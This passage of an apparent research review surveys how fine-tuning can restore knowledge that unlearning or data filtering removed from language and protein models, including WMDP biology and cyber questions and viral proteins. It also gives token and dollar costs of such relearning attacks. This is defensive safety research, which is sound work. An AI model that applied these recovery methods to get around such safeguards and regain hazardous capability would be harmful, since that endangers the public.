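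RepNoise aims to protect a model against fine-tuning by adding noise to its representations of harmful material. When Deeb and Roger searched through more learning rates and training lengths than usual, the protected model did as well as the original after the same training.

The design also needs facts that can be separated so that learning some doesn't help with the others, and few skills split up that way. For example, nobody can divide the ability to write code into two halves so that practicing one doesn't help with the other. Results about facts therefore don't show whether unlearning can remove a skill.

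### Recovery through loosely related text

Someone trying to restore unlearned knowledge may not have any of the removed text. In 2024, Hu and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning on harmless text about a neighboring subject could restore it, an effect that researchers now call benign relearning. In their simplest test, they trained Llama-2-7b on Harry Potter material and then made it unlearn that material. They fine-tuned it again on excerpts from which they had removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", and tested whether the model could produce the name again. They ran a similar test with Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, and TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. The fine-tuning text left out one book per author, and they tested whether the model could name the missing book.

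In both tests, the missing name returned in more than 70 percent of cases when the unlearning had been light. Longer unlearning made the name harder to recover. More fine-tuning did not always help recover it, since success on TOFU dropped after 40 steps. Both tests have the weakness that Deeb and Roger identified, because the models had been fine-tuned on the material shortly before unlearning it.

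Hu and colleagues also ran experiments on WMDP, with Zephyr-7b-beta and Llama-3-8b. They picked 15 questions, found related public articles, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background, checking that none contained a direct answer to a test question. They then asked the fine-tuned models 70 questions without the answer options and had another model grade the replies. In one example they print, the grade was 8 before unlearning, 1 after, and 8 again after fine-tuning on two public articles. The grade measures how relevant a reply is to the question, so a fluent but wrong reply could also score well.

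In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that the form of the sentences used for relearning matters more than their topic, which challenges the natural explanation that related text reminds the model of the subject. They first repeated the experiments behind BLUR, a 2025 benchmark that had found more recovery from more closely related text. In its Harry Potter test, passages about Harry himself led to the most recovery, followed by general text about wizards and then "lorem ipsum" filler. But the sets of text differed in size, so one pass through a larger set gave the model more training steps. BLUR also scored each model only once, at the end, although recovery often peaked earlier.

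Yoon and colleagues trained on every set of text for the same number of steps, tested the model after each step, and kept the peak score. They used 9 steps for WMDP and 30 for Harry Potter, with 16 examples per step. Related text lost most of its advantage, and in the Harry Potter test the filler worked about as well as the passages about Harry.

Yoon and colleagues then ran a more direct test on TOFU with Llama-2-7b-chat. The model had to forget the full names of ten invented authors. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the forgotten questions. To measure similarity of form, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another and scaled the result so that identical sentences score 1. The set about the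 same authors scored 0.23, and the set with the same wording scored 0.45.

The set with the same wording restored more of the forgotten names under all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, training on this set brought names back within a few updates, while training on the set about the same authors brought back none, even though that set could contain the answer. In Yoon and colleagues' example, the set about the same authors states an author's name and birthplace, and the forgotten question asks for the name of the author born there.

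Their explanation is that unlearning mostly suppresses the wrong words. Every answer in the forget set begins with nearly the same phrase, "The full name of the author", and only the name at the end differs. They divided the model's loss on the repeated phrase by its loss on the name, and this ratio kept rising during unlearning, so the model was losing the phrase faster than the name. Fine-tuning on sentences of the same form restores the phrase, and the model can then produce the name, which it had barely forgotten.

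This may partly explain why Deeb and Roger's test works so well, since their fine-tuning and held-out questions share the multiple-choice format. It does not weaken their conclusion, because the format contains no dates. The explanation is less convincing for BLUR. On the Harry Potter sets, the similarity scores are 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18, and differences that small can't explain much. The argument rests mostly on the TOFU experiment, whose sentences are far more uniform than ordinary prose.

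If repeated wording is the problem, varying it should help. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the forget questions before unlearning, which lowered their similarity to the fine-tuning set from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, fine-tuning no longer brought the names back. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, with its average score on the retain set rising from 0.16 to 0.31. A company that sells fine-tuning could adopt this method cheaply and has a reason to, because it can screen customers' data for forbidden topics but can hardly reject everything that shares a sentence pattern with the forget set.

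According to Yoon and colleagues, Łucki and colleagues (2024) also found in an adversarial study of unlearning for AI safety that fine-tuning on unrelated data can bring knowledge back.

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) compared unlearned image classifiers with a reference model trained from scratch without the forgotten images, a comparison that most language-model studies lack. Unlearning lowered the classifiers' accuracy on those images to around 50 percent, but fine-tuning on the retain set alone, which contained none of them, raised it to nearly 100 percent. The reference model stayed at 50 percent after the same fine-tuning. The retain set therefore couldn't have taught the classifiers the missing images, and they must have still had the information. The effect appeared across a wide variety of unlearning methods.

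### Which interventions restore knowledge

Fine-tuning is one of several ways to look for suppressed knowledge. Others that take less computation include jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions), a few worked examples in the prompt, and quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compared these with fine-tuning and found that only fine-tuning reliably restored forgotten knowledge.

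They call forgetting "catastrophic" if the model also loses its other abilities, and "reversible" if brief fine-tuning restores its performance on the forget set. The ideal is forgetting that is neither, which they found exceptionally hard to achieve, though they report one case that seems to qualify.

A single round of unlearning on Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, usually had mild, reversible effects. One method, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's behavior on retain text, lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9 percent to between 66 and 71 percent, depending on the learning rate. One pass through the forget set brought it back to about 77 percent. Xu and colleagues also simulated a developer who receives up to 100 removal requests in a row, using Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B. With moderate settings, some methods made the models collapse on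 both the forget and retain sets, but fine-tuning restored performance on both, while harsher settings caused permanent damage.

Prompting and quantization failed to recover the knowledge in the collapsed but recoverable models. Xu and colleagues attribute this to prompts leaving the weights unchanged and quantization barely changing them, so neither can repair the lost representations. Someone who tested such a model only with jailbreaks would conclude that the knowledge was gone. Even a complete breakdown of the model is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge was removed.

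Their measure of reversibility is less strict than Deeb and Roger's, however. They measured only whether the old score returns, and fine-tuning on the whole forget set can teach the material again. They also tried text from the retain set and unrelated text, in amounts matched to the forget set. Only these two sources can separate recovery from reteaching, and both improved the model more slowly than the forget set did.

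### Why a fresh copy forgets what the original keeps

Unlearning methods usually change a model's outputs, on the assumption that its weights will change accordingly. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested what would happen if such a method completely succeeded in changing the outputs, in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, with Korean as the forget domain, and a reference model on the English text alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to match the reference model's next-token probabilities in both languages, until almost no difference remained.

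The two models now produced nearly the same outputs. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the reference model. This model learned Korean about as fast as the reference model did. Since the bilingual model and the third model had the same teacher and ended with nearly the same outputs, the difference in their speed must come from their starting weights.

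In distillation, a student model is trained to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities. A student that starts from random weights can learn only what the teacher's outputs reveal. If the teacher suppresses Korean, its predictions on Korean text contain little to learn from, so the student doesn't acquire the Korean knowledge still stored in the teacher's weights. A student that starts as a copy of the bilingual model already contains that knowledge, and training it to match the teacher's outputs creates little pressure to erase it.

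Developers don't have a reference model to use as a teacher, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearned models. They applied RMU and two other methods to the bilingual model and to one that had learned arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the forget domain, and distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialized student. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and in some cases almost as well as the reference model. The results depended on the quality of the teacher. On arithmetic, RMU left only 62 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction, against 80 percent for a method that pushes the model's predictions on the forget text towards uniform guessing. The student distilled from the RMU model was also less resistant to relearning.

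Training a student from scratch costs a great deal. UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), the method that Lee and colleagues propose, damages the unlearned model only partly and then repairs it by distillation. The student's starting weights are

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ stands for the weights after unlearning, $N$ is random noise of the kind used to start a new model, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to give up, and $\beta$ scales the noise. At $\alpha = 0$ the student starts as the unlearned model. At $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$ it starts from scratch. The original weights survive in diluted form, so the repair goes faster, but so might some of the stored knowledge.

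More damage made the models more resistant to relearning but required more compute. For Korean, resistance rose roughly linearly with damage, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. For arithmetic, the benefit became meaningful only from about $\alpha = 0.55$. Lee and colleagues report that the strongest setting matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

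This comparison applies to a developer who already has a trained model and is deciding whether to start over. A developer who has not trained one yet would need compute for both the original model and UNDO, or 160 to 180 percent of what a single filtered run takes. If the developer was going to distill the model anyway, as many do to make it cheaper to run, the unlearning step adds little compute. Perfect filtering is easy when the forget domain is a separate language, but in biology, where ordinary and dangerous knowledge share a vocabulary, both the filter and the teacher would do worse.

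UNDO did less well on a realistic task. Lee and colleagues applied it to Google's Gemma-2-2B, with WMDP as the forget domain and $\alpha = 0.25$. It made the model more resistant to relearning in every configuration, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88 percent on average, and other methods reached a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled for too short a time, on text amounting to 0.015 percent of the original training data, compared with 20 to 35 percent in the small experiments. Their explanation is plausible, but the main result remains untested on a model of useful size.

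### Moving the weights further away

Distillation into a damaged copy takes the model far from its original weights. Siddiqui and colleagues found that, in their image classifiers, this distance predicted how well an unlearned model would resist relearning. They measured it as the $L_2$ distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of weights. Linear mode connectivity, which describes whether a model stays accurate all along the straight line between two sets of weights, also predicted resistance. If the model does stay accurate, fine-tuning can easily move it back to the original weights.

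They therefore propose a family of methods that use these properties to guide unlearning, and report state-of-the-art resistance to relearning in their classifiers. These methods may be hard to apply to language models if, as Rosati and colleagues argue, a defender has little room to use distance there. UNDO suggests that a defender can make room by damaging the whole network, but must then spend compute repairing it.

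Tran and Woo's unlearning method includes a related step that repeatedly blends the current weights with newly drawn random ones. They reason that a network is usually harder to optimize before training than after it. With enough rounds of blending, the weights would look like those of an untrained network.

### Layered unlearning

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suggest why fine-tuning on some unlearned facts brings back the others. Standard unlearning may create one shared mechanism, an "inhibitor", that blocks the whole forget set. Fine-tuning on any part of the set would then disable the inhibitor and bring back the rest.

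Their method tries to create several inhibitors. It splits the forget set into parts, say A, B and C. The first stage trains the model to unlearn A while keeping B and C. The second unlearns A and B while keeping C, and the third unlearns all three. Because the model had to block A while B was still intact, the block on A should survive when someone restores B.

Qian and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B with WMDP, using Deeb and Roger's procedure. They fine-tuned on one part and measured accuracy on another, with either multiple-choice questions or running text as the training material. The scores are percentages, guessing earns 25, and lower scores mean better protection:

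| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, running text | Layered RMU, running text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43 | 26 | 50 | 36 |
| B | A | 41 | 31 | 48 | 44 |
| C | B | 39 | 34 | 44 | 42 |
| A | B | 41 | 40 | 45 | 49 |
| A | C | 45 | 50 | 49 | 54 |
| B | C | 46 | 50 | 48 | 54 |

Someone with only part C can hardly recover A, but someone with A recovers C more easily than under plain RMU. This suggests unlearning the most dangerous material first, although Qian and colleagues split the questions at random and did not test that order here.

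Fine-tuning on running text removed much of the gain. It raised scores by 5 points on average for plain RMU, and by 10 points for the layered version when the fine-tuning used a later part and the test used an earlier one. RMU does its unlearning on running text, so running text may share the form that the unlearning suppressed. The results may therefore fit the idea that sentence form drives recovery, even though running text looks nothing like the test questions.

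The method is also harder to apply than ordinary unlearning. Each stage needs its own tuning, and the model has to learn to tell every pair of parts apart, so the difficulty grows roughly with the square of the number of parts. Qian and colleagues allowed accuracy on retained knowledge to fall by up to 10 percent, twice the drop that Deeb and Roger allowed in their main comparison.

### Unlearning in the minor components

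Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, attribute the weakness to the directions in which unlearning changes a model's activations. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most across a body of text. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. They found that unlearning mostly changes the activations along the dominant directions. Fine-tuning reversed these changes almost completely, often by more than 90 percent, but reversed the changes along minor directions much less.

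Their theory gives a formula for the share of the change along direction $k$ that fine-tuning reverses in $T_r$ steps:

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction and $c$ is a constant. If a dominant direction has recovered 95 percent after some number of steps, a direction with a hundredth of its variance would have recovered only 3 percent, and would need a hundred times as many steps to reach 95 percent. The derivation treats training as linear and assumes that the relearning text varies along the same dominant directions as the forget set, so it is more a guide to the pattern than a prediction.

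The method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), calculates the dominant directions on the forget set and subtracts them from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. This pushes the change into the minor directions. Xiao and colleagues added it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which scrambles the outputs of the parts of the network that seem to store facts. They also combined it with CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the weight updates. On Deeb and Roger's test with the WMDP biology questions, the results in percent were:

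| Method | Forget accuracy before fine-tuning | Held-out accuracy after fine-tuning | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.0 | 48.7 | 46.5 |
| RMU + CIR | 27.9 | 47.6 | 63.7 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 32.2 | 39.5 | 63.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 29.1 | 57.5 | 60.3 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
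| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

On its own, MCU lowers the recovered score by only about one point. Most of the improvement for MLP Breaking comes from CIR, and adding MCU then lowers the score to about the level of guessing. The full combination also loses almost no general knowledge, while plain RMU lost nearly 20 points in this comparison. On the cybersecurity questions, the score recovered to 31.6 percent with the same combination, compared with 55.8 percent for MLP Breaking alone and 57.6 percent for the original model. Xiao and colleagues also checked that the choice of directions matters by subtracting random directions instead, which left the cybersecurity score at 37.6 percent after fine-tuning.

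A score of 26.4 percent after fine-tuning is the best result on this test among the methods described here. It is much less clear whether this score shows removal, because according to the formula, the changes in minor directions do come back, though slowly. Xiao and colleagues respond that the training signal along these directions averages out, so even unlimited fine-tuning could not reliably rebuild them, but this argument depends on the same simplified picture of training. The layered models looked stronger against questions than against running text, so running text would be an obvious next test for the minor-component models, along with a wider range of learning rates. Xiao and colleagues leave jailbreaks and quantization to future work.

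## Relearning experiments on models trained without the knowledge

Fine-tuning an unlearned model can bring back knowledge that its weights still hold. A model that never trained on the forget domain has to learn that knowledge for the first time. The amount of fine-tuning it needs shows how hard the subject is to learn for a model that already knows the related material.

### Ten thousand steps on biology papers

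O'Brien and colleagues ran the longest of the early tests on filtered models. Their unfiltered baseline is weaker than other open models of its size because they stopped training it once it passed 50 percent on the WMDP biology questions and spent the rest of their compute on filtering experiments.

Before fine-tuning, the filtered models did no better than chance when they judged each answer without seeing the other options. On the multiple-choice questions without shortcuts, they scored below the baseline but slightly above models treated with circuit breaking. Circuit breaking is a post-training method that changes a model's activations on forget text until they point in an unrelated direction. A developer who looked only at these scores might have preferred circuit breaking.

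O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the papers that had supplied the filter's key terms. Each run went through the papers twice, totaling 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. They did four runs per model, two that changed all the weights and two that changed only a small set of added weights. Fine-tuning had undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training safeguards.

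O'Brien and colleagues fixed the fine-tuning at 305 million tokens in advance and compared how much each model gained. They didn't train until a filtered model reached parity, so the figure doesn't measure how much training recovery takes. They also plot the average of the four runs, although the best run would be more informative about this and may have got further. The fine-tuning text, however, was about as good as an attacker could hope for.

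O'Brien and colleagues don't think 10,000 steps is a lot. They write that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. They expect good training text to be the scarcer resource and guess that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

They also repeated the fine-tuning with ordinary encyclopedia text instead of the biology papers. The filtered models' biology scores did not change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. General encyclopedia text can't teach a model much virology, so this test distinguishes suppression from removal more clearly than the biology fine-tuning does.

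O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether teaching models false biology would work better than filtering alone. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false information, some of it subtle and some drastic, and mixed the results into the last phase of training. The models seemed slightly slower to learn the subject afterwards, but there was no compelling gain over filtering alone, and the false papers often raised scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology was enough to help the models guess.

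### Filtering at different model sizes

Rathi and Radford used their series of models to test how well filtering works as models grow, with medicine as the forget domain. At 521 million parameters, they compared document and token filtering at many levels of strictness. At the same loss on medical text, models trained with token filtering were consistently better at biology.

Both kinds of filter damaged medical knowledge more in larger models. At the largest size, the effective compute slowdown on medicine was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for the version of token filtering that replaces forget tokens with a placeholder. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The models trained with token filtering answered common health questions correctly at least ten times less often than the baseline. Some of their replies were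 fluent but false, and others were circular.

To measure relearning, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its loss on such papers matched the unfiltered baseline's. At 1.8 billion parameters, they compared the number of tokens needed with the number for a model treated with RMU:

| Method | Tokens to parity, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
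| Token filtering, loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering, placeholder | 13 |

The RMU model started with a much higher loss than the filtered models, but its loss fell steeply as soon as fine-tuning began, while theirs fell gradually. A high starting loss was again a poor guide to how long relearning would take.

Slowdown and the number of tokens needed for relearning rank the two main filters in the same order, but the gaps between the filters are very different on the two measures. The placeholder version has about 230 times the slowdown of document filtering but takes only about 9 times as many tokens to undo. RMU fell further behind filtering as the models grew.

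Filtering also depends on accurate labels. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11 percent of tokens, and the reference labels also contained errors. When they flipped more labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold could make up for a poor classifier in larger models, with some loss of performance on other subjects.

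### Confining a subject to removable weights

Some researchers accept that some labels will be wrong and try to control where in the network the knowledge ends up. Shilov and colleagues do this with Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which reserves a few attention heads and hidden units in each layer of a language model for the forget domain. Attention heads carry information between tokens, and hidden units process each token separately. In one experiment, SGTM reserved 1 of 32 heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer.

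What the model learns from a piece of text then depends on its label:

- On text that the classifier confidently assigns to the forget domain, the training algorithm computes the weight changes as usual and then discards all those outside the reserved weights.
- On text that the classifier confidently assigns to the retain domain, the algorithm sets the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
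- Text without a confident label trains the whole network normally.

When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently, and the forget domain should go with them.

Shilov and colleagues first tried this on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish, using a 64-million-parameter model with Spanish as the forget domain. They hid a growing share of the Spanish text among the unlabeled stories to imitate a classifier that misses some of it. With ordinary filtering, the model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly once even a little Spanish got past the filter. With SGTM, the loss dropped much more slowly, although the model was somewhat worse at English than a filtered one.

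The likely reason is that once the reserved weights have learned Spanish, further Spanish text tends to train them even when it is mislabeled. Shilov and colleagues measured how strongly each part of the network changed during training and found that unlabeled Spanish stories mostly changed the reserved weights. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network in larger models, but this was tested only up to 64 million parameters.

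They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed biology. A weak filter dropped only articles that a classifier labeled as biology, while a strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of general ability, the SGTM model had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model, but it needed more training to reach that level, which accounts for the 6 percent compute penalty.

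Under fine-tuning, the SGTM model took 92 million biology tokens to match the baseline's loss, the same as the strictly filtered model and about seven times as many as the model treated with RMU. The weakly filtered model took 85 million. Deleting the reserved weights made the model about as hard to teach as one that had never seen the text. Strict filtering, which also threw out three neighboring subjects, increased the number of tokens needed to relearn biology by only about 8 percent over weak filtering.

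Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, apply the same principle to a different problem. A developer might want to give a trusted laboratory a model that knows virology and everyone else a model that doesn't. Filtering would require a separate training run for each version. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer, and the developer can switch the modules on or off. The layer's output is

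$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the input, $E_1$ is the core, $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on.

Text on a sensitive subject always trains that subject's module. It also trains the core some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). The core is deliberately trained on this text because that makes the model better at the subject when the module is on, but it also means that some of the knowledge remains in the core after the module is removed.

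The main experiment used models of 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text plus about 40 million tokens on each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a fairly rare programming language that stood in for private code. Roland and colleagues measure the results with a compute ratio, the fraction of its training the baseline had completed when it reached the same loss. This is roughly the inverse of the effective compute slowdown. In an earlier test on children's stories, the ratio for a forgotten type of story was 0.65 after filtering and 0.61 with GRAM, so the models predicted these stories as well as the baseline did about two thirds of the way through training. The deficits are small, presumably because the models can learn most of what they need to predict these stories from the others.

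To test whether knowledge was gone or only hidden, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a fixed sample of about half a million tokens from the removed subject and kept the best result. A GRAM model with a module switched off resisted relearning about as well as a filtered model and much better than an unlearned one. They describe the sample as a stand-in for an attacker with limited means, and expect that substantially more text or compute would restore part of the knowledge even in filtered models. The test therefore shows that GRAM about matches filtering at one modest amount of fine-tuning, but not how much text or compute it would take to undo either.

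GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and with both methods the deficit on removed subjects grew with model size. When only some of the sensitive text was labeled, GRAM removed far more knowledge than filtering did. According to the announcement, Roland and colleagues regard the work as preliminary, and Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not applied GRAM to its production models.

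### Training against the removed text

SGTM and GRAM aim to match a filtered model. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, try to beat one by also training against the removed text. They remove the most medical documents, totaling 20 percent of tokens, from a web collection and train the model on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which make up 5 percent of the original collection. Normal training then continues from the changed weights.

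Glarou and Jaggi trained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters and compared them with three alternatives: document filtering alone, token filtering with placeholders, and document filtering followed by RMU. For each model they searched for the fine-tuning settings that reached the unfiltered baseline's loss on medical papers with the fewest tokens. At the largest size, with about 20 training tokens per parameter, pretraining used some 20.6 billion tokens, which gives these shares:

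| Method, at 1.03 billion parameters | Rise in loss on medical questions before fine-tuning | Tokens to parity | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million | 0.0007% |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 0.23 million | 0.0011% |
| DETER | 4.09 | 2.09 million | 0.010% |

RMU left the model with the highest loss on medical questions, but relearning the medical knowledge took only 1.5 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. After DETER, relearning took about 20 times as many tokens as after filtering. The DETER model's loss on general text was almost the same as the unfiltered baseline's, and its performance on biology fell less than under RMU or token filtering.

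The timing of the gradient ascent probably matters a good deal. Applying it to a finished model tends to badly damage other abilities, but during pretraining the ordinary training steps keep repairing that damage. Glarou and Jaggi also tried six more elaborate objectives, such as pushing the model towards uniform guessing, and plain gradient ascent gave the best trade-off.

Unlearning can raise a model's loss sharply without making the knowledge harder to relearn. Training algorithms keep running statistics about recent weight changes, and Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate statistics for ordinary and ascent steps. When the two shared statistics in a 113-million-parameter model, the rise in loss on medical papers went from 0.47 to 10.99, but nearly all of the extra loss vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Restoring the knowledge took 1.62 times as many tokens as restoring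 it in a model trained on filtered data, compared with 1.66 times for separate statistics. Sharing statistics also ruined the model's knowledge of biology, yet someone judging by the test score alone would have chosen that version.

Undoing DETER took 3 times as many tokens as undoing document filtering in the smallest model and 20 times as many in the largest. The number of tokens needed rose from 0.39 million to 2.09 million for DETER and fell slightly for document filtering. Pretraining grew faster, so the tokens needed to undo DETER fell from about 0.017 to 0.010 percent of the pretraining total. The largest model also used a gentler setting for the ascent and a stricter one for token filtering, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of the smaller models. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once.

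DETER's lead over token filtering is less secure than the table suggests. Glarou and Jaggi kept fine-tuning their two largest models well past parity, to 0.08 percent of pretraining, or about 16 million tokens for the largest model. By then, DETER and token filtering had about the same loss on medical questions, though DETER still did better than document filtering.

With the filtered model as the reference, the largest DETER model has an anamnesis index of about 20, which suggests added resistance to relearning rather than more thorough forgetting. Glarou and Jaggi leave identifying the mechanism inside the network to future work.

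### Far behind, but quick to catch up

Relearning takes very little text, even with DETER. Undoing document filtering took 0.10 million tokens, which is roughly 75,000 English words, or about one book. DETER raises this to 2.09 million tokens, or about twenty books. Rathi and Radford found that a filtered model can be thousands of times behind in pretraining terms, so it seems odd that such a model could catch up with so little text.

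Part of the explanation is that the slowdown compares whole training runs. If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so a 7,000-fold cut in compute corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller. Rathi and Radford's filtered model of 1.8 billion parameters would predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered model of 21 million. But the filtered model lacks only medical knowledge, so it has much less to learn in fine-tuning.

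The slowdown also exaggerates the gap that fine-tuning has to close. With an illustrative power-law exponent of 0.1, a slowdown of 30 means the attacker only has to reduce the loss by a factor of about 1.4.

The most medical 5 percent of the training text for Glarou and Jaggi's largest unfiltered model would amount to about a billion tokens. The filtered model matched the unfiltered model's loss after training on one ten-thousandth as much text, about a book's worth of papers. It can't have learned all the same medicine from so little, so matching the loss must require much less than equal knowledge.

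The most likely reason is that a model's average loss on medical papers depends not only on facts but also on the papers' layout, recurring phrases and common technical words. A model that already reads English well can learn these patterns from a few dozen papers. The unfiltered baseline had learned from educational web pages and was not fine-tuned on medical papers before the comparison. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by giving the original model the same fine-tuning as the treated one. Neither Rathi and Radford nor Glarou and Jaggi did this, so their token counts probably understate how many tokens it takes to restore medical knowledge, as opposed to fluency in medical prose.

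The experiment shows parity after 0.10 million tokens, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is back by then. Filtering still fails as a safeguard, because an attacker can continue training past parity.

### The price in dollars

The most complete accounting of what relearning costs in money comes from protein language models. These models train on the amino acid sequences of proteins and learn to predict a hidden amino acid from the others. Biologists use them for tasks such as judging how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release them with open weights, and some first filter viral proteins out of the training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* tests how well this filtering protects the models.

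The researchers trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and close relatives, which made up 4.8 percent of the sequences. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.1 percent. Performance on other proteins hardly changed under any filter. On viral proteins, the filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered ones as size increased. From the smallest size to the largest, the models trained without viral proteins improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but almost exactly as much for other proteins.

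In models with 650 million parameters, the broader filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrower one but increased the loss on viral proteins by only 1.6 times as much.

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. To put a price on this, they assumed that an Nvidia H100, a common processor for AI work, runs at 34 percent of its peak of 989 trillion operations per second and rents for 4 dollars an hour. An hour of rental then buys about 1.2 exaFLOPs, or $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ operations. The table gives recovery of language-modeling loss after the broadest filter. Its token counts, and the dollar figures for the two smaller models, follow from the team's formula for counting operations:

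| Parameters | Fine-tuning tokens | ExaFLOPs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 260–390 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 920–1,050 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 790–1,310 million | 14–24 | $47–79 |

Each range runs from the last test the model failed to the first it passed. The 8- and 35-million-parameter models had already recovered by their first test. The range for the 3-billion-parameter model is so wide because the researchers tested it only four times. Its upper end is the final test of the run.

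The cost clearly rises with model size, and the paper suggests that it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. The last step in the table, from 650 million to 3 billion parameters, is weak support for that. Processing one token takes about four times as many operations at the larger size, and the ranges of tokens overlap, so most or all of the increase in dollars may come from the larger model being more expensive to run rather than from it needing more tokens. Between 150 and 650 million parameters, the number of tokens more than doubled.

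By the same formula, pretraining the largest model would cost about 19,000 dollars, so recovery took between 0.25 and 0.42 percent of the original compute. The researchers tried only one method, which adjusts all the weights, and say that cheaper methods plausibly exist. The recovered model performed slightly worse on other proteins.

In this study, the recovery extended beyond the loss to predictions of laboratory measurements. The team trained the recovered and unfiltered 3-billion-parameter models further on laboratory measurements of mutations. On viral measurements that neither had seen, the rank correlations between their predictions and the measurements (on a scale from −1 to 1) were within 0.001 of each other. The filtered model that had not recovered scored 0.063 lower.

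In another of their tests, the measured recovery depended heavily on whether the baseline got the same training. They fine-tuned the filtered model only on mutation data for non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 percent of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, leaving the filtered model 0.091 behind, so the gap between them shrank by only about a fifth.

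The protein study also estimates the price of the biology test on the 6.9-billion-parameter language models. O'Brien and colleagues reported about 17 hours on two H200 processors for their fine-tuning runs. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* takes this as the total for all four runs and estimates that a single run that changes all the weights takes close to 10 processor-hours, or about 50 dollars at 5 dollars an hour. As a rough check, the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token gives about 12.6 exaFLOPs for 305 million tokens, which also comes to about 10 hours on the assumptions above. The 50 dollars covers one complete run, and would cover full recovery only if the filtered model had reached parity by the end of that run.

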